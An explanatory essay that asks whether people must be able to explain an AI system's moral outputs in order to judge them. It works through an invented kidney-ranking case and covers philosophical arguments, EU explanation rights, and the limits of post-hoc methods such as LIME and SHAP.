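# Whether humans must be able to explain an AI's moral decisions in order to judge them

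## The question and the argument for requiring explanations

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer moral questions when they rank patients, advise people on dilemmas or carry out instructions that can harm someone. A moral output is anything an AI system produces that states or settles what ought to be done, whether a ranking, a piece of advice or an action. The verdict is the output's conclusion, apart from any reasons given for it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the person who has to decide if a verdict is right needs an explanation, meaning an account of what in fact led the system to its output.

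In an invented case, a hospital has one donor kidney and forty patients who could use it. A program trained on several thousand rankings by earlier committees puts a 58-year-old woman who has spent six years on dialysis in thirty-fourth place. Before anyone operates, a new committee of two surgeons, a nurse, an ethicist and a member of the public has to say whether the ranking is morally right. Its members have her file, which lists her age, tissue type, other illnesses, home address and five missed clinic appointments last year, but they do not know which of these lowered her ranking. The program could have produced the same list by giving weight to how long the kidney would probably last in her body, which many people would defend, or to the appointments she missed, perhaps because the clinic is two bus rides from her home.

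### Why a trained network is a black box

The committee can inspect the program, but this will not help much if the program is a neural network.

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple fixed function to the next layer. The patient's file goes in as a row of numbers and a score comes out. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how an algorithm sets the weights. Developers start from some initial weights, use a "loss function" to measure how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels in the training data, and let the algorithm adjust the weights repeatedly to reduce the loss. They then test the result on cases not used in training. For the kidney program, the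 "correct" labels are the places that earlier committees gave. Nothing in the procedure makes any single weight stand for age, need or desert.

Anyone with the file can therefore read every number in the network. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, call this transparency in a "numerically trivial sense", because nobody can survey the weights together and state the rule they carry out. They borrow two terms from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. A system is algorithmically transparent when people know the rules that govern its behaviour, and structurally transparent when they can also see how the code carries out those rules. The training procedure has both properties, and beginners in machine learning often program it as an exercise, but the trained network generally has neither. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) similarly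 describes network logic as formally precise but "largely semantically unintelligible". An engineer could tell the committee that a certain weight is −0.083, and given enough years could even recompute the woman's score with pencil and paper, but still be unable to say whether the missed appointments counted against her.

Programmers decide what ordinary software does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. Generative AI systems, by contrast, are "grown more than they are built", a phrase Amodei takes from his colleague Chris Olah. Researchers have since worked out parts of what goes on inside such models, but in September 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* still said that leading developers admit they do not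 fully understand their own systems.

Secrecy can also produce a black box, and people often confuse it with complexity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between models too complex for anyone to follow and models whose owners keep them private. One program that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending is private but, according to its documentation, not especially complex. A hospital could deal with secrecy by requiring disclosure in the purchase contract, but disclosure would not make a complex model easier to follow. Similarly, Stein and Raidl point out that designers have full access to every step of training and still cannot explain much of what happens. They attribute this to training's dependence on the initial weights, feedback within the optimisation and the particular training data, and they conclude that some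 of the opacity may be irreducible. The committee's difficulty is with the finished network. Stein and Raidl would call it prediction opacity, meaning that people do not know which patterns in the world the trained function has encoded.

### What the committee could be judging

"Is the ranking right?" combines several questions, and an evaluator (the person or group doing the judging) can answer one without answering the others.

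The committee might judge the verdict by asking whether this woman ought to be ranked thirty-fourth. It could answer that from the forty files, without considering the program.

The members might judge the reasons the program gives. Suppose it prints "low expected graft survival" beside the patient's name. They can ask whether that reason, if true, would support her place. They are then assessing a justification, which is an account of why the output is right or acceptable, regardless of how the program produced it.

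Judging the process means finding out what moved her down the ranking and asking whether it should have. Philosophers would say the committee is comparing motivating reasons, the considerations that produced the ranking, with normative reasons, the considerations that count in favour of it.

Finally, the committee might judge the system's reliability, meaning how often its rankings have been right over many cases. This requires someone to have marked the earlier rankings right or wrong.

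These judgements differ in practice. If the program penalised the missed appointments, but a kidney would have lasted only a short time in this patient anyway, the verdict may be defensible even though the process was bad. The printed reason may be excellent but have played no part in the calculation. And a program that gets 97 rankings in 100 right may have got this one wrong. Much of the disagreement about explanation arises because people are judging different things. An account of how the network works is of little use to someone interested only in the verdict, but it is almost all that someone judging the process has to examine.

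### The argument

The case for requiring an explanation rests on four premises.

1. To judge a moral answer correct, and not merely agree with it, an evaluator needs either a standard to check it against or grounds to trust how the system reached it.
2. Disputed moral cases have no agreed standard.
3. Grounds to trust how the system reached an answer require knowing which considerations produced it.
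4. Knowing which considerations produced it requires an explanation that is faithful, in the sense that it matches what actually caused the output, and that the evaluator can understand.

Therefore, in disputed moral cases, explainability is a precondition for judging an AI system's answer correct.

Premise 1 allows two ways of reaching a judgement, through a standard or through trust. Premise 2 rules out the first, and premises 3 and 4 together imply that the second requires an explanation. The reasoning is valid provided that "a standard" in premise 1 means one that the parties to the dispute share. A surgeon on the committee may well check the ranking against her own theory of fair allocation. On this reading, she learns only whether the ranking fits her theory, and a colleague with a different theory has no reason to accept the result. The conclusion is about judging the ranking and leaves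 open whether the ranking is right, which it could be even if nobody could tell.

In mathematics, people can trust an answer because they understand how it was produced or because they can check it against a standard. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map by having a computer check 1,834 graphs, which took more than a month and produced a proof too long for any human to go through. Duede and Davey, following the philosopher Tyler Burge, hold that Appel and Haken still knew the theorem by reasoning alone, because they understood exactly what the program was doing and it did what they would have done themselves. Duede and Davey deny that a neural network trained to sort graphs into four-colourable and not would give the same kind of knowledge, even if it had never made a mistake, since nobody knows what procedure it follows. But if an opaque network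 writes out a formal proof and a transparent proof-checker accepts it, they hold that the mathematician does have that knowledge, even if no human could read the proof. The checker supplies the standard, so nobody needs to understand how the network produced the proof.

The kidney committee has no such checker. There is no procedure that could test the ranking and settle, to all five members' satisfaction, whether it is fair. Premise 2 is based on this idea.

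Each premise is open to objection. Premise 1 may be false if a person can see that a moral answer is right by thinking the case through, without a shared standard or any view about how the machine reached it. Premise 2 may be true but matter little, because lay people and experts largely agree on what adequate conduct is in many everyday domains, as Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. Premise 3 conflicts with the view, reported in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, that one can establish a black box's reliability without understanding its inner workings. Premise 4 may fail if the committee can learn what mattered in another way, such as from an auditor who understands the system when the committee's own members do not.

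A more general objection is that the argument would also count against relying on human judgement. Fortune (2025) reports that some AI experts dismiss the black box problem because human minds are often inscrutable too, sometimes even to their owners, and people rely on one another every day. If the committee may accept a senior surgeon's judgement without a faithful account of how the surgeon reached it, a defender of the four premises needs a reason to treat the program differently.

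### How machine ethics came to ask for reasons

The demand is older than current AI systems. It comes from machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines whose conduct is morally acceptable, and much of the field's vocabulary goes back to the philosopher James Moor. His 2009 article *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* sorts machines by their relation to ethics. Ethical impact agents merely have effects that matter morally, as a watch does when it gets its owner to an appointment on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety or honesty built into their design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information across varied situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the main example, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor thought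 that robot ethics should aim at explicit agents, which would act from ethical principles and not just in accordance with them. The kidney program's committee cannot tell from a list of names whether the program is an explicit agent.

Moor also asked how people could tell whether such a machine made good decisions. They could compare its decisions with those of humans, as in what others call a moral Turing test, or ask it to justify them. Moor preferred asking for justifications because, as he explains in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), people judge ethical decisions by "somewhat fuzzy standards", so a mismatch with some human's decision shows little about the machine's competence. If a robot's justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, that would establish its competence inductively, one area at a time. This view is close to premise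 2, but it does not lead Moor to premise 4. He wanted justifications, which may be persuasive whatever caused the decision, and he thought people could best assess overall competence without examining the robot's design or hardware. He also thought people may have good reason to make some decisions themselves even when a machine would make them well.

In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) went further and listed "scrutability", the ability to understand how a system reached a decision, among the requirements for machines that reason about ethics. People put up with a satellite navigation system that picks strange routes without explanation, but Dennis and Fisher argue that they are less likely to put up with a system that violates their privacy and cannot explain why. Scrutability might mean that people can inspect the documents setting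 out the machine's rules, extract an explanation after a decision, or reconstruct the decision from a recorder once something has gone wrong. Dennis and Fisher attribute to Moor the view that explicit agents should be able to justify their choices. In the 2007 and 2009 articles, Moor does not include that ability in his definition of an explicit agent, but he does propose asking such agents for justifications as probably the best test of their competence.

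GenEth, one of the systems Dennis and Fisher examined, can explain its choices easily. It learned a principle from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. It scores two options on each ethical feature, such as harm or respect for autonomy, subtracts one set of scores from the other, and applies inequalities that determine which option to prefer for any combination of differences. It explains a choice by reporting the differences and citing the principle. A kidney program built this way could report to the committee that one patient ranks above another because her expected benefit is at least two points greater and their waiting times are nearly equal. Most of the early systems were closer to GenEth than to a neural network, so requiring them to show their reasoning was not a demanding standard. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 ethical machines and found that only about a tenth of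 the authors relied purely on learning.

In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) proposed joining machine ethics and machine explanation in a single design. In their example, also set in a hospital, a care robot with a limited battery serves three patients in separate rooms. It can resuscitate the patient in front of it, which will leave it stranded, or it can go and recharge to be ready for emergencies that will probably come later. With suitable probabilities, recharging has the higher expected utility. Baum and colleagues hold that a robot should not be built to act that way, mainly because nobody who saw it leave a dying patient would trust it again. They would constrain the robot with explicit moral principles, ranked by priority, and generate its explanations from the same principles. They argue that even if machines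 behaved as well as is logically possible, nobody could in good conscience promote their use in many areas while people could neither justifiably trust them nor understand their reasons.

That is a claim about trust and adoption. The four-premise argument goes further, making explanation a condition of knowing whether the machine behaved well. In a more recent restatement, *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, Speith (2024) makes the more modest claim that when a machine produces an unacceptable outcome, explanations can help people find which of its moral capacities is defective. But somebody must already have recognised the outcome as unacceptable, so the explanation helps with the repair rather than with that judgement.

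The clearest source for Premise 2 is the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues. Testing software means comparing its output with a ground truth, a set of answers known to be right. Whether a photograph shows a giraffe, for example, is a matter of fact. Whether there are objective moral facts is controversial, and even those who believe in them concede that they are much harder to establish than what a photograph shows. Popular opinion, expert opinion and the law could each stand in for the missing answers, but each has defects. In 2020 the survey found no benchmarks (fixed sets of cases with a standard for scoring a system's answers) for verifying that an ethical machine worked as it should. More than half of the researchers had evaluated their systems informally or not at all, and nearly 35% of the machines gave any explanation of their output.

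## Explaining a decision and justifying it

Under Premise 1, an evaluator can judge a moral answer correct only by applying a standard or by trusting how the system reached it. The kidney committee also seems able to weigh the reasons for and against the 58-year-old woman's place in the ranking directly. If this is a way of judging the ranking correct, Premise 1 is false and the four-premise argument fails.

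### Motivating and normative reasons

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend this option in detail in *Justifiability and AI*. Their case depends on the difference between motivating and normative reasons. People explain an action by giving motivating reasons, which moved the agent, and justify it by giving normative reasons, which count in its favour whether or not they moved anyone.

In their example, John thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. When the donation van visits his university, he gives blood for the first time because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. He could have asked his doctor for a test but could not be bothered. His wish to know and his belief that donating would tell him explain why he gave blood, but they do not justify it, since the doctor's test would have told him just as much without putting anyone else at risk.

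Babic and colleagues think that people judging an AI system's decisions need only normative reasons. They consider a decision justifiable if there is a "sufficiently acceptable ethical justification" for how it distributes expected benefits and harms. They want people to work out that justification and are sceptical about automating the task, because the facts a model is trained on cannot determine which ethical principle to adopt. They conclude that people can trust a model that nobody can explain if it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable.

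### The case against requiring an explanation

Babic and colleagues argue that understanding a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Patients have trusted paracetamol for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues attribute this trust to clinical trials and the institutions behind them. The example shows that people can reasonably rely on something without knowing how it works, but it does not refute premise 1, which already allows for cases where there is a standard to measure against. A drug trial has such a standard because patients can say whether their headaches have gone, but no trial could count fair rankings in that way.

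To show that understanding is not sufficient, Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates organs using accepted factors with proper weights, but also cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They rightly say that anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less. But an evaluator would want to know about the car, and she finds out only because the algorithm is transparent. If a neural network had learned the same rule, a committee looking for reasons to support each patient's place would probably have found some, because a small penalty seldom moves a patient to an indefensible place. Babic and colleagues accept in a note that understanding a system can be enough to make people distrust it.

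Their main analogy comes from law. A US federal appeals judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact, including its view of whether a witness was credible. She asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, but this makes no legal difference if the written reasons are sound. Similarly, a judge may have to decide whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act include wetlands, which depends on such things as how wetlands connect to rivers and what the drafters intended. If she privately wants to protect wetlands, that makes her interpretation neither more nor less persuasive.

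Babic and colleagues then discuss a case very like the committee's, in which an automated system has placed a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney and Tom demands to know why. They would look at how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how well he could cope with major surgery and how many years of good life he would gain compared with other patients. They would also consider limits that hold whatever the consequences, such as never taking race, ethnicity or religion into account.

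Such reasoning can also count against a ranking. Suppose the queue contains fifty Black patients aged 21 to 30, all in good health, and fifty white patients aged 51 to 60, all in poor health. The system gives the white patients the first fifty places and puts Tom, who is Black, fifty-seventh. It is hard to see what could justify this, and an evaluator can say so without knowing anything about the program.

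Babic and colleagues then imagine that a series of coin flips produced the same list, which raises a problem for their own view. Someone could now defend Tom's place as the result of a neutral procedure, although Babic and colleagues think a lottery would ordinarily be the wrong way to allocate organs. The list is identical in both versions, so anyone who offers this defence has to know how it was produced. The rule about race raises the same problem, because Tom cannot tell from his place in the queue whether the calculation used his race. Some justifications include a claim about the process, and an evaluator needs an explanation, or some substitute for one, to find out whether that claim is true.

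In Babic and colleagues' example of a flu outbreak, a hospital treats the sickest patients first and ends up refusing Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may still be sound if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's tests miss illness more often in Black patients. Babic and colleagues say that the assessment depends on why the imbalance occurs, so here too the evaluator has to know what produced the decisions.

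### The decision and the decider

Before Babic and colleagues, Robbins argued in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, and that people wrongly attach it to whoever or whatever makes the decision. When his daughter hits her brother, Robbins expects her to explain herself. When she suddenly starts dancing and cannot say why, he does not mind, because dancing harms nobody. Requiring every AI system to be explainable would be like requiring a child to explain everything she does.

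It would also rule out useful tools. Robbins cites a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It is right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and on average detects the problem 30 seconds sooner. He would judge it by its accuracy. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) suggests a more flexible rule. We have a duty to make algorithms explicable when their use is morally significant, but other duties can outweigh it. For example, a hospital might be justified in choosing an inscrutable diagnostic system because it makes fewer mistakes.

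A kidney ranking can harm people, so Robbins would require reasons for it. But he thinks a machine-learning system's reasons are useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan and lists the applicant's height and a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin as the reasons. A loan officer will overrule it because she knows that neither should count, whereas she will accept a refusal based on debts and income because she knows that those should. But if the acceptable considerations are already known, the bank could have written them into an ordinary program and had no need for machine learning. Where nobody knows which considerations are acceptable, as with the brushstrokes of a modern painting, the explanation gives people no basis for accepting or rejecting the result. Robbins concludes that people should not use machine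 learning for any decision that requires an explanation.

Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations matter without knowing how much weight each should have. A law school might agree to admit students only on college grades and an admission-test score, and still use machine learning to find the combination that picks out the most talented applicants. This is a good answer for the law school, which can see later how its students performed. It helps the kidney committee less, since its members disagree about how many years of expected graft survival should outweigh a year on dialysis. A program trained on earlier rankings would learn the weights that earlier committees used, which may have been wrong.

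A better reply to Robbins is that people often recognise a bad consideration when they see it, even if they would never have thought to list it. Nobody drafting rules for organ allocation would think to rule out sports car ownership as a factor, but everyone would object if they learned that a ranking had used it. Committee members who cannot agree on how to weigh age against waiting time may all agree that a patient should not be denied a kidney because her clinic is two bus rides away. An explanation is therefore likely to help a divided committee more in rejecting a ranking than in approving one.

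### What a justification leaves open

Babic and colleagues present their view as a way to carry out Robbins's proposal, but Robbins does not think evaluators can look only at the decision. He imagines choosing a chess move because it makes the board look balanced. The move might be the best one, and a good player could then justify it, but nobody should take his advice about the next move.

The committee faces the same problem. The patients who missed appointments may currently also be the ones in whom a kidney would not last, so a program that penalises missed appointments produces a list the members can defend. This may not be true of future patients. The members could look for a justification of every new list, but then they would be doing the work they wanted the program to do. Babic and colleagues partly avoid the problem by requiring the model to be reliable as well as justifiable,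 but the committee would then need the program to have a track record of correct moral decisions.

They also concede in a footnote that an appeal judge would care about evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe. They call this an extreme exception, but if only sound written reasons matter, it is not obvious why a bribe should make any difference. One answer is that the appeal judge accepted findings she had not checked herself, such as the trial judge's finding that a witness was lying. It makes sense to accept such a finding only from someone who was trying to get it right.

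The committee depends on the program in a similar way. Its members can agree that a kidney likely to fail within four years should go to somebody else, but the four-year estimate came from the program. They can judge how much that reason should count without knowing whether it is true. As they take more of the facts from the program, they can settle less by moral argument alone.

An agent's motives can also be evidence about whether the act was good. A nurse who watched John give blood would think well of him. If she then learned why he had come, she would not let anyone use the blood, because his motive suggests that it may be infected. Similarly, an explanation might show that the program had ranked the woman low because of a drug on her medication list. Members who had overlooked the drug might then change their minds about how she should be ranked.

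Justifications are also too easy to find. The short expected life of the graft would support putting the woman thirty-fourth, but her six years on dialysis would support putting her third. Babic and colleagues accept that justifications are typically not unique and that people can produce false ones. They still see requiring a justification as a check on power, because decision-makers must then state something that others can attack. But if the committee could have found a respectable justification for either place, finding one for thirty-fourth does not show that thirty-fourth is correct.

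To show that, the members would have to agree on how the competing reasons compare, which premise 2 rules out. They may still be able to show that the ranking is defensible, meaning that someone reasoning well from acceptable considerations could have reached it. An appeal judge does much the same when she upholds a decision she would not have made herself.

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, take the opposite view from Babic and colleagues and hold that a person endorsing an output needs to know the system's motivating reasons. They argue that a bank employee who approves a loan without knowing what supported the recommendation is acting as an instrument of the AI system, and can say only that "the AI said so". If she knows the system's reasons, she can compare them with her own principles and adopt or reject them. They are right that an employee who only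 repeats a recommendation has not judged it. But an employee who doesn't know the system's reasons could still read the application, see that the applicant's income easily covers the repayments, and approve the loan for that reason. She would then be acting on a reason of her own, whatever the recommendation was based on.

Premise 1 is therefore too strong. People who can get the facts independently can weigh the reasons for a single verdict and judge it defensible. The premise is more plausible when evaluators want to know whether the program used a forbidden consideration or how it will treat the next patient.

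### Whether it is unfair to ask more of machines

If the committee needs to know what caused the program's decision before relying on it, it seems to need to know what caused the senior surgeon's decision too. But people are often bad at reporting what caused their own decisions.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues gave people stories about acts that were offensive but apparently harmless. In one, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception and keep it secret. Many participants said that this was wrong and mentioned the danger of birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded these harms, they often dropped these reasons but still said the act was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. Edward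 Royzman and colleagues challenged that interpretation in 2015. They found that many participants had not believed the story's assurance that nobody would be harmed, so those participants may have had a reason for their verdict all along.

In other experiments, people sincerely gave reasons for choices they never made. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes a study of "choice blindness" in which participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the switch and explained why they had preferred the face they had turned down.

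Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), whose argument Peters quotes, use such findings to reject a double standard. They call the thinking behind many human choices "far from transparent" and deny that human decisions are more transparent than algorithmic ones. On this view, people who accept a surgeon's after-the-fact reasons should accept similar reasons from a machine. Zerilli later proposed testing whether a machine's reasons predict its decisions at least as accurately as people's stated reasons predict theirs. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

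Peters argues that human and machine decisions are not equally opaque, because people tend to regulate themselves by the reasons they give. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of work experience. If she then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. Knowing this, she has a motive to treat experience as important from now on, even if something else drove the first decision.

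Peters supports this with follow-up studies of choice blindness. When participants later saw the same faces again, they kept choosing the one they had defended rather than the one they had originally picked. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) misled people about how they had rated a policy statement. Many then defended an opinion they had never expressed, and the change in their views could last at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for the new opinion.

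Peters contrasts this with a program that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while a second program, meant to explain the first, reports that the first uses age. Age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, so the explanation will often fit the results. But it will remain false until a programmer notices, because the second program has no influence on the first. A judge who claimed to go by age would be under some pressure to start doing so.

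This is a good argument about future decisions, but it does not make people's reports of past ones any more accurate. The participants who defended the wrong photograph were still mistaken about what they had chosen, even if they later came to prefer that face. The committee may therefore learn no more about today's ranking from a surgeon's stated reason than from a machine's, yet still be better able to predict how she will rank future patients. Peters does not claim that this always happens, and knew of no study that had directly compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. Peters argues partly from the observation that people seldom accuse one another of failing to live up to their reasons. That is weak evidence, since few people see enough of a surgeon's decisions to notice. The argument also concerns systems in which one program decides and another explains.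 A language model that writes out its reasons before answering may be different, because its answer can depend on what it has written.

It also does not seem unfair to demand more information about a machine's decision where that information is easier to get and where a hidden mistake would affect more people. The committee can remove the missed appointments from the woman's file and run the program again to see whether she moves up the list, but it cannot remove them from a surgeon's memory. A hospital may also use the same program for every patient for years, whereas one surgeon on a committee of five has colleagues who can outvote her.

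### What European law requires

Babic and colleagues hold that a right to a justification is what matters to people subject to automated decisions. European Union law mostly gives them something closer to a right to an explanation.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Its non-binding preamble also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but lawyers have long disputed whether the regulation contains such a right.

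*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a case in which a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The court responsible for enforcing that finding then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the agency had to do in practice.

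The judges answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. According to the CJEU's press release, the company "must describe the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data went into the decision. The word "actually" makes this a duty to explain the refusal, not to show that it was right. The company could not satisfy it with a good argument for refusing her if that argument had played no part in the assessment. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025* summarises the duty as explaining the procedure and principles instead of disclosing the algorithm, with closed proceedings where trade secrets are involved. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still going through the EU's legislative process on 1 July 2026.

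The GDPR right might not help the kidney patient, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and a committee has the final say in her case. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also covers decisions that people make using a system's output. It applies to high-risk systems in areas listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a person can invoke it if a decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

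The part of Article 86 about the system's role requires an explanation, because it concerns what happened. What counts as the main elements of the decision is less clear. If Article 86 covered the kidney program, the hospital might list the considerations its committee relied on, and these could differ from the ones that affected the program's output. The wording would not oblige the hospital to show that the decision was right. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), says that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. To do that, the patient would need to know what had counted against her. She would also need another rule, such as a ban on discrimination, to show that it should not have counted.

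It is not entirely clear whether people can already use Article 86. The AI Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force a few days earlier, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates. On a plain reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. An organisation could argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until December 2027, and the dates alone do not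 show whether that argument is correct.

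## Explanations computed after the decision

Premise 4 calls for an explanation that is faithful and that the evaluator can understand. Nobody can read such an explanation off a neural network's weights, so developers often use a second program that feeds cases to the finished network, records the scores it outputs and summarises the pattern. The summary is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the decision. Babic and colleagues think such explanations are presented as giving motivating reasons but don't give them. Whether they are right depends on what these programs calculate.

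### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) starts from the idea that even a complicated model may behave simply near a single case, just as a short piece of a curve looks almost straight. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that would go like this for the 58-year-old woman's score:

1. List the items in her file that people can understand, such as "six years on dialysis" and "five missed appointments".
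2. Make several thousand altered copies of the file, each with a random selection of items switched off.
3. Run every copy through the kidney program and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles her real file.
5. Find the linear formula that best reproduces the weighted scores. A linear formula adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each item, and LIME keeps only a few items so that people can read it.

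LIME picks the formula g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the program, L is the error of g on the copies weighted by π, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The committee might then read "missed appointments: −6, short expected graft survival: −2", which means that the best simple imitation of the program, for files like hers, subtracts six points for missed appointments.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they already knew. Each model used at most ten words to decide whether a product review was favourable, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the words that mattered. But they warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user. Each explanation also applies to only one case. As Babic and colleagues point out, two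 people refused a loan by the same model can get different formulas, because a linear approximation that fits the model near one case need not fit it near another.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides a model's score among its features, the separate items of information the model takes in. SHAP uses a method from game theory for sharing a joint cost or gain, which Babic and colleagues illustrate with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the ride costs $10 and Bob's joining adds another $10. If Bob books first, it costs $15 and Alice's joining adds $5. Averaged over the two orders, Alice's share is $7.50 and Bob's is $12.50.

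With n features, the share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are fixed at this patient's values, so the second bracket is the change in that average when i is added. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

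Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline score, an absent feature must get nothing, and if a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another, its share in the first must not be smaller. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so in practice programs estimate the shares from a sample of the sets. They also commonly fill in missing values from other patients' files as if the features were independent, which can produce impossible records, such as a 30-year-old patient with 35 years on dialysis.

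### Two rules with one explanation

Suppose a kidney program considers only whether a patient has waited a long time and whether her need is high. One hospital uses an all-or-nothing rule, which gives 10 points to patients with both and nothing to anyone else. Another uses an additive rule, which gives 5 points for each. The baseline is a patient with neither.

| Patient | All-or-nothing rule | Additive rule |
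|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Long wait only | 0 | 5 |
| High need only | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| SHAP shares for the patient with both | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, high need adds nothing if it comes first and 10 points if it comes after the long wait, so it averages 5 points. Under the additive rule, it adds 5 points in either order, so the average is again 5. The long wait also averages 5 points under each rule.

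The two rules express different moral principles. A patient who fell dangerously ill last week gets 5 points from the second hospital and none from the first, where urgency doesn't count until she has waited. Many people would find it indefensible to give her none. But a committee that read "5 for need, 5 for waiting" and approved it would not know which principle it had approved.

SHAP's shares are the correct averages, but they leave out how the two considerations combine. LIME can do slightly better. If it weights all four patients equally, its best formula also gives each factor 5 points under both rules, but the formula is exact for the additive rule and wrong by 2.5 points for every patient under the all-or-nothing rule. A committee that saw those errors would know that the explanation was missing something, though not what. It could find out by running the program on a patient with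 high need and no long wait.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a similar problem affects a large class of models. Their theorem covers methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the score and the average baseline score. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the share it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties, but the theorem does not cover LIME. The class of possible models must include functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent, and some baseline cases must lie outside the neighbourhood of the case in question. The proof also assumes features that vary continuously,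 such as age, so the two-rule example illustrates the problem but is not an instance of the theorem.

Suppose the committee wants to know whether the program would score the woman lower if she were slightly older, and it has only the SHAP share for age. It can use any test to turn that number into a yes or a no. If the test has at least an 80% chance of detecting an age penalty in every program that has one, it also has at least an 80% chance of a false alarm for some program that has none. In general, the test's specificity is at most 1 minus its sensitivity, which is no better than guessing.

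If a program uses only one feature, that feature's SHAP share is the patient's score minus the average score of the comparison patients. If the woman's score is average, her age gets a share of zero, however steeply the score falls with age around 58. A share of zero therefore does not show that a program ignored a feature, and a positive share does not show that more of the feature would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer drug trials in which researchers nonetheless took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

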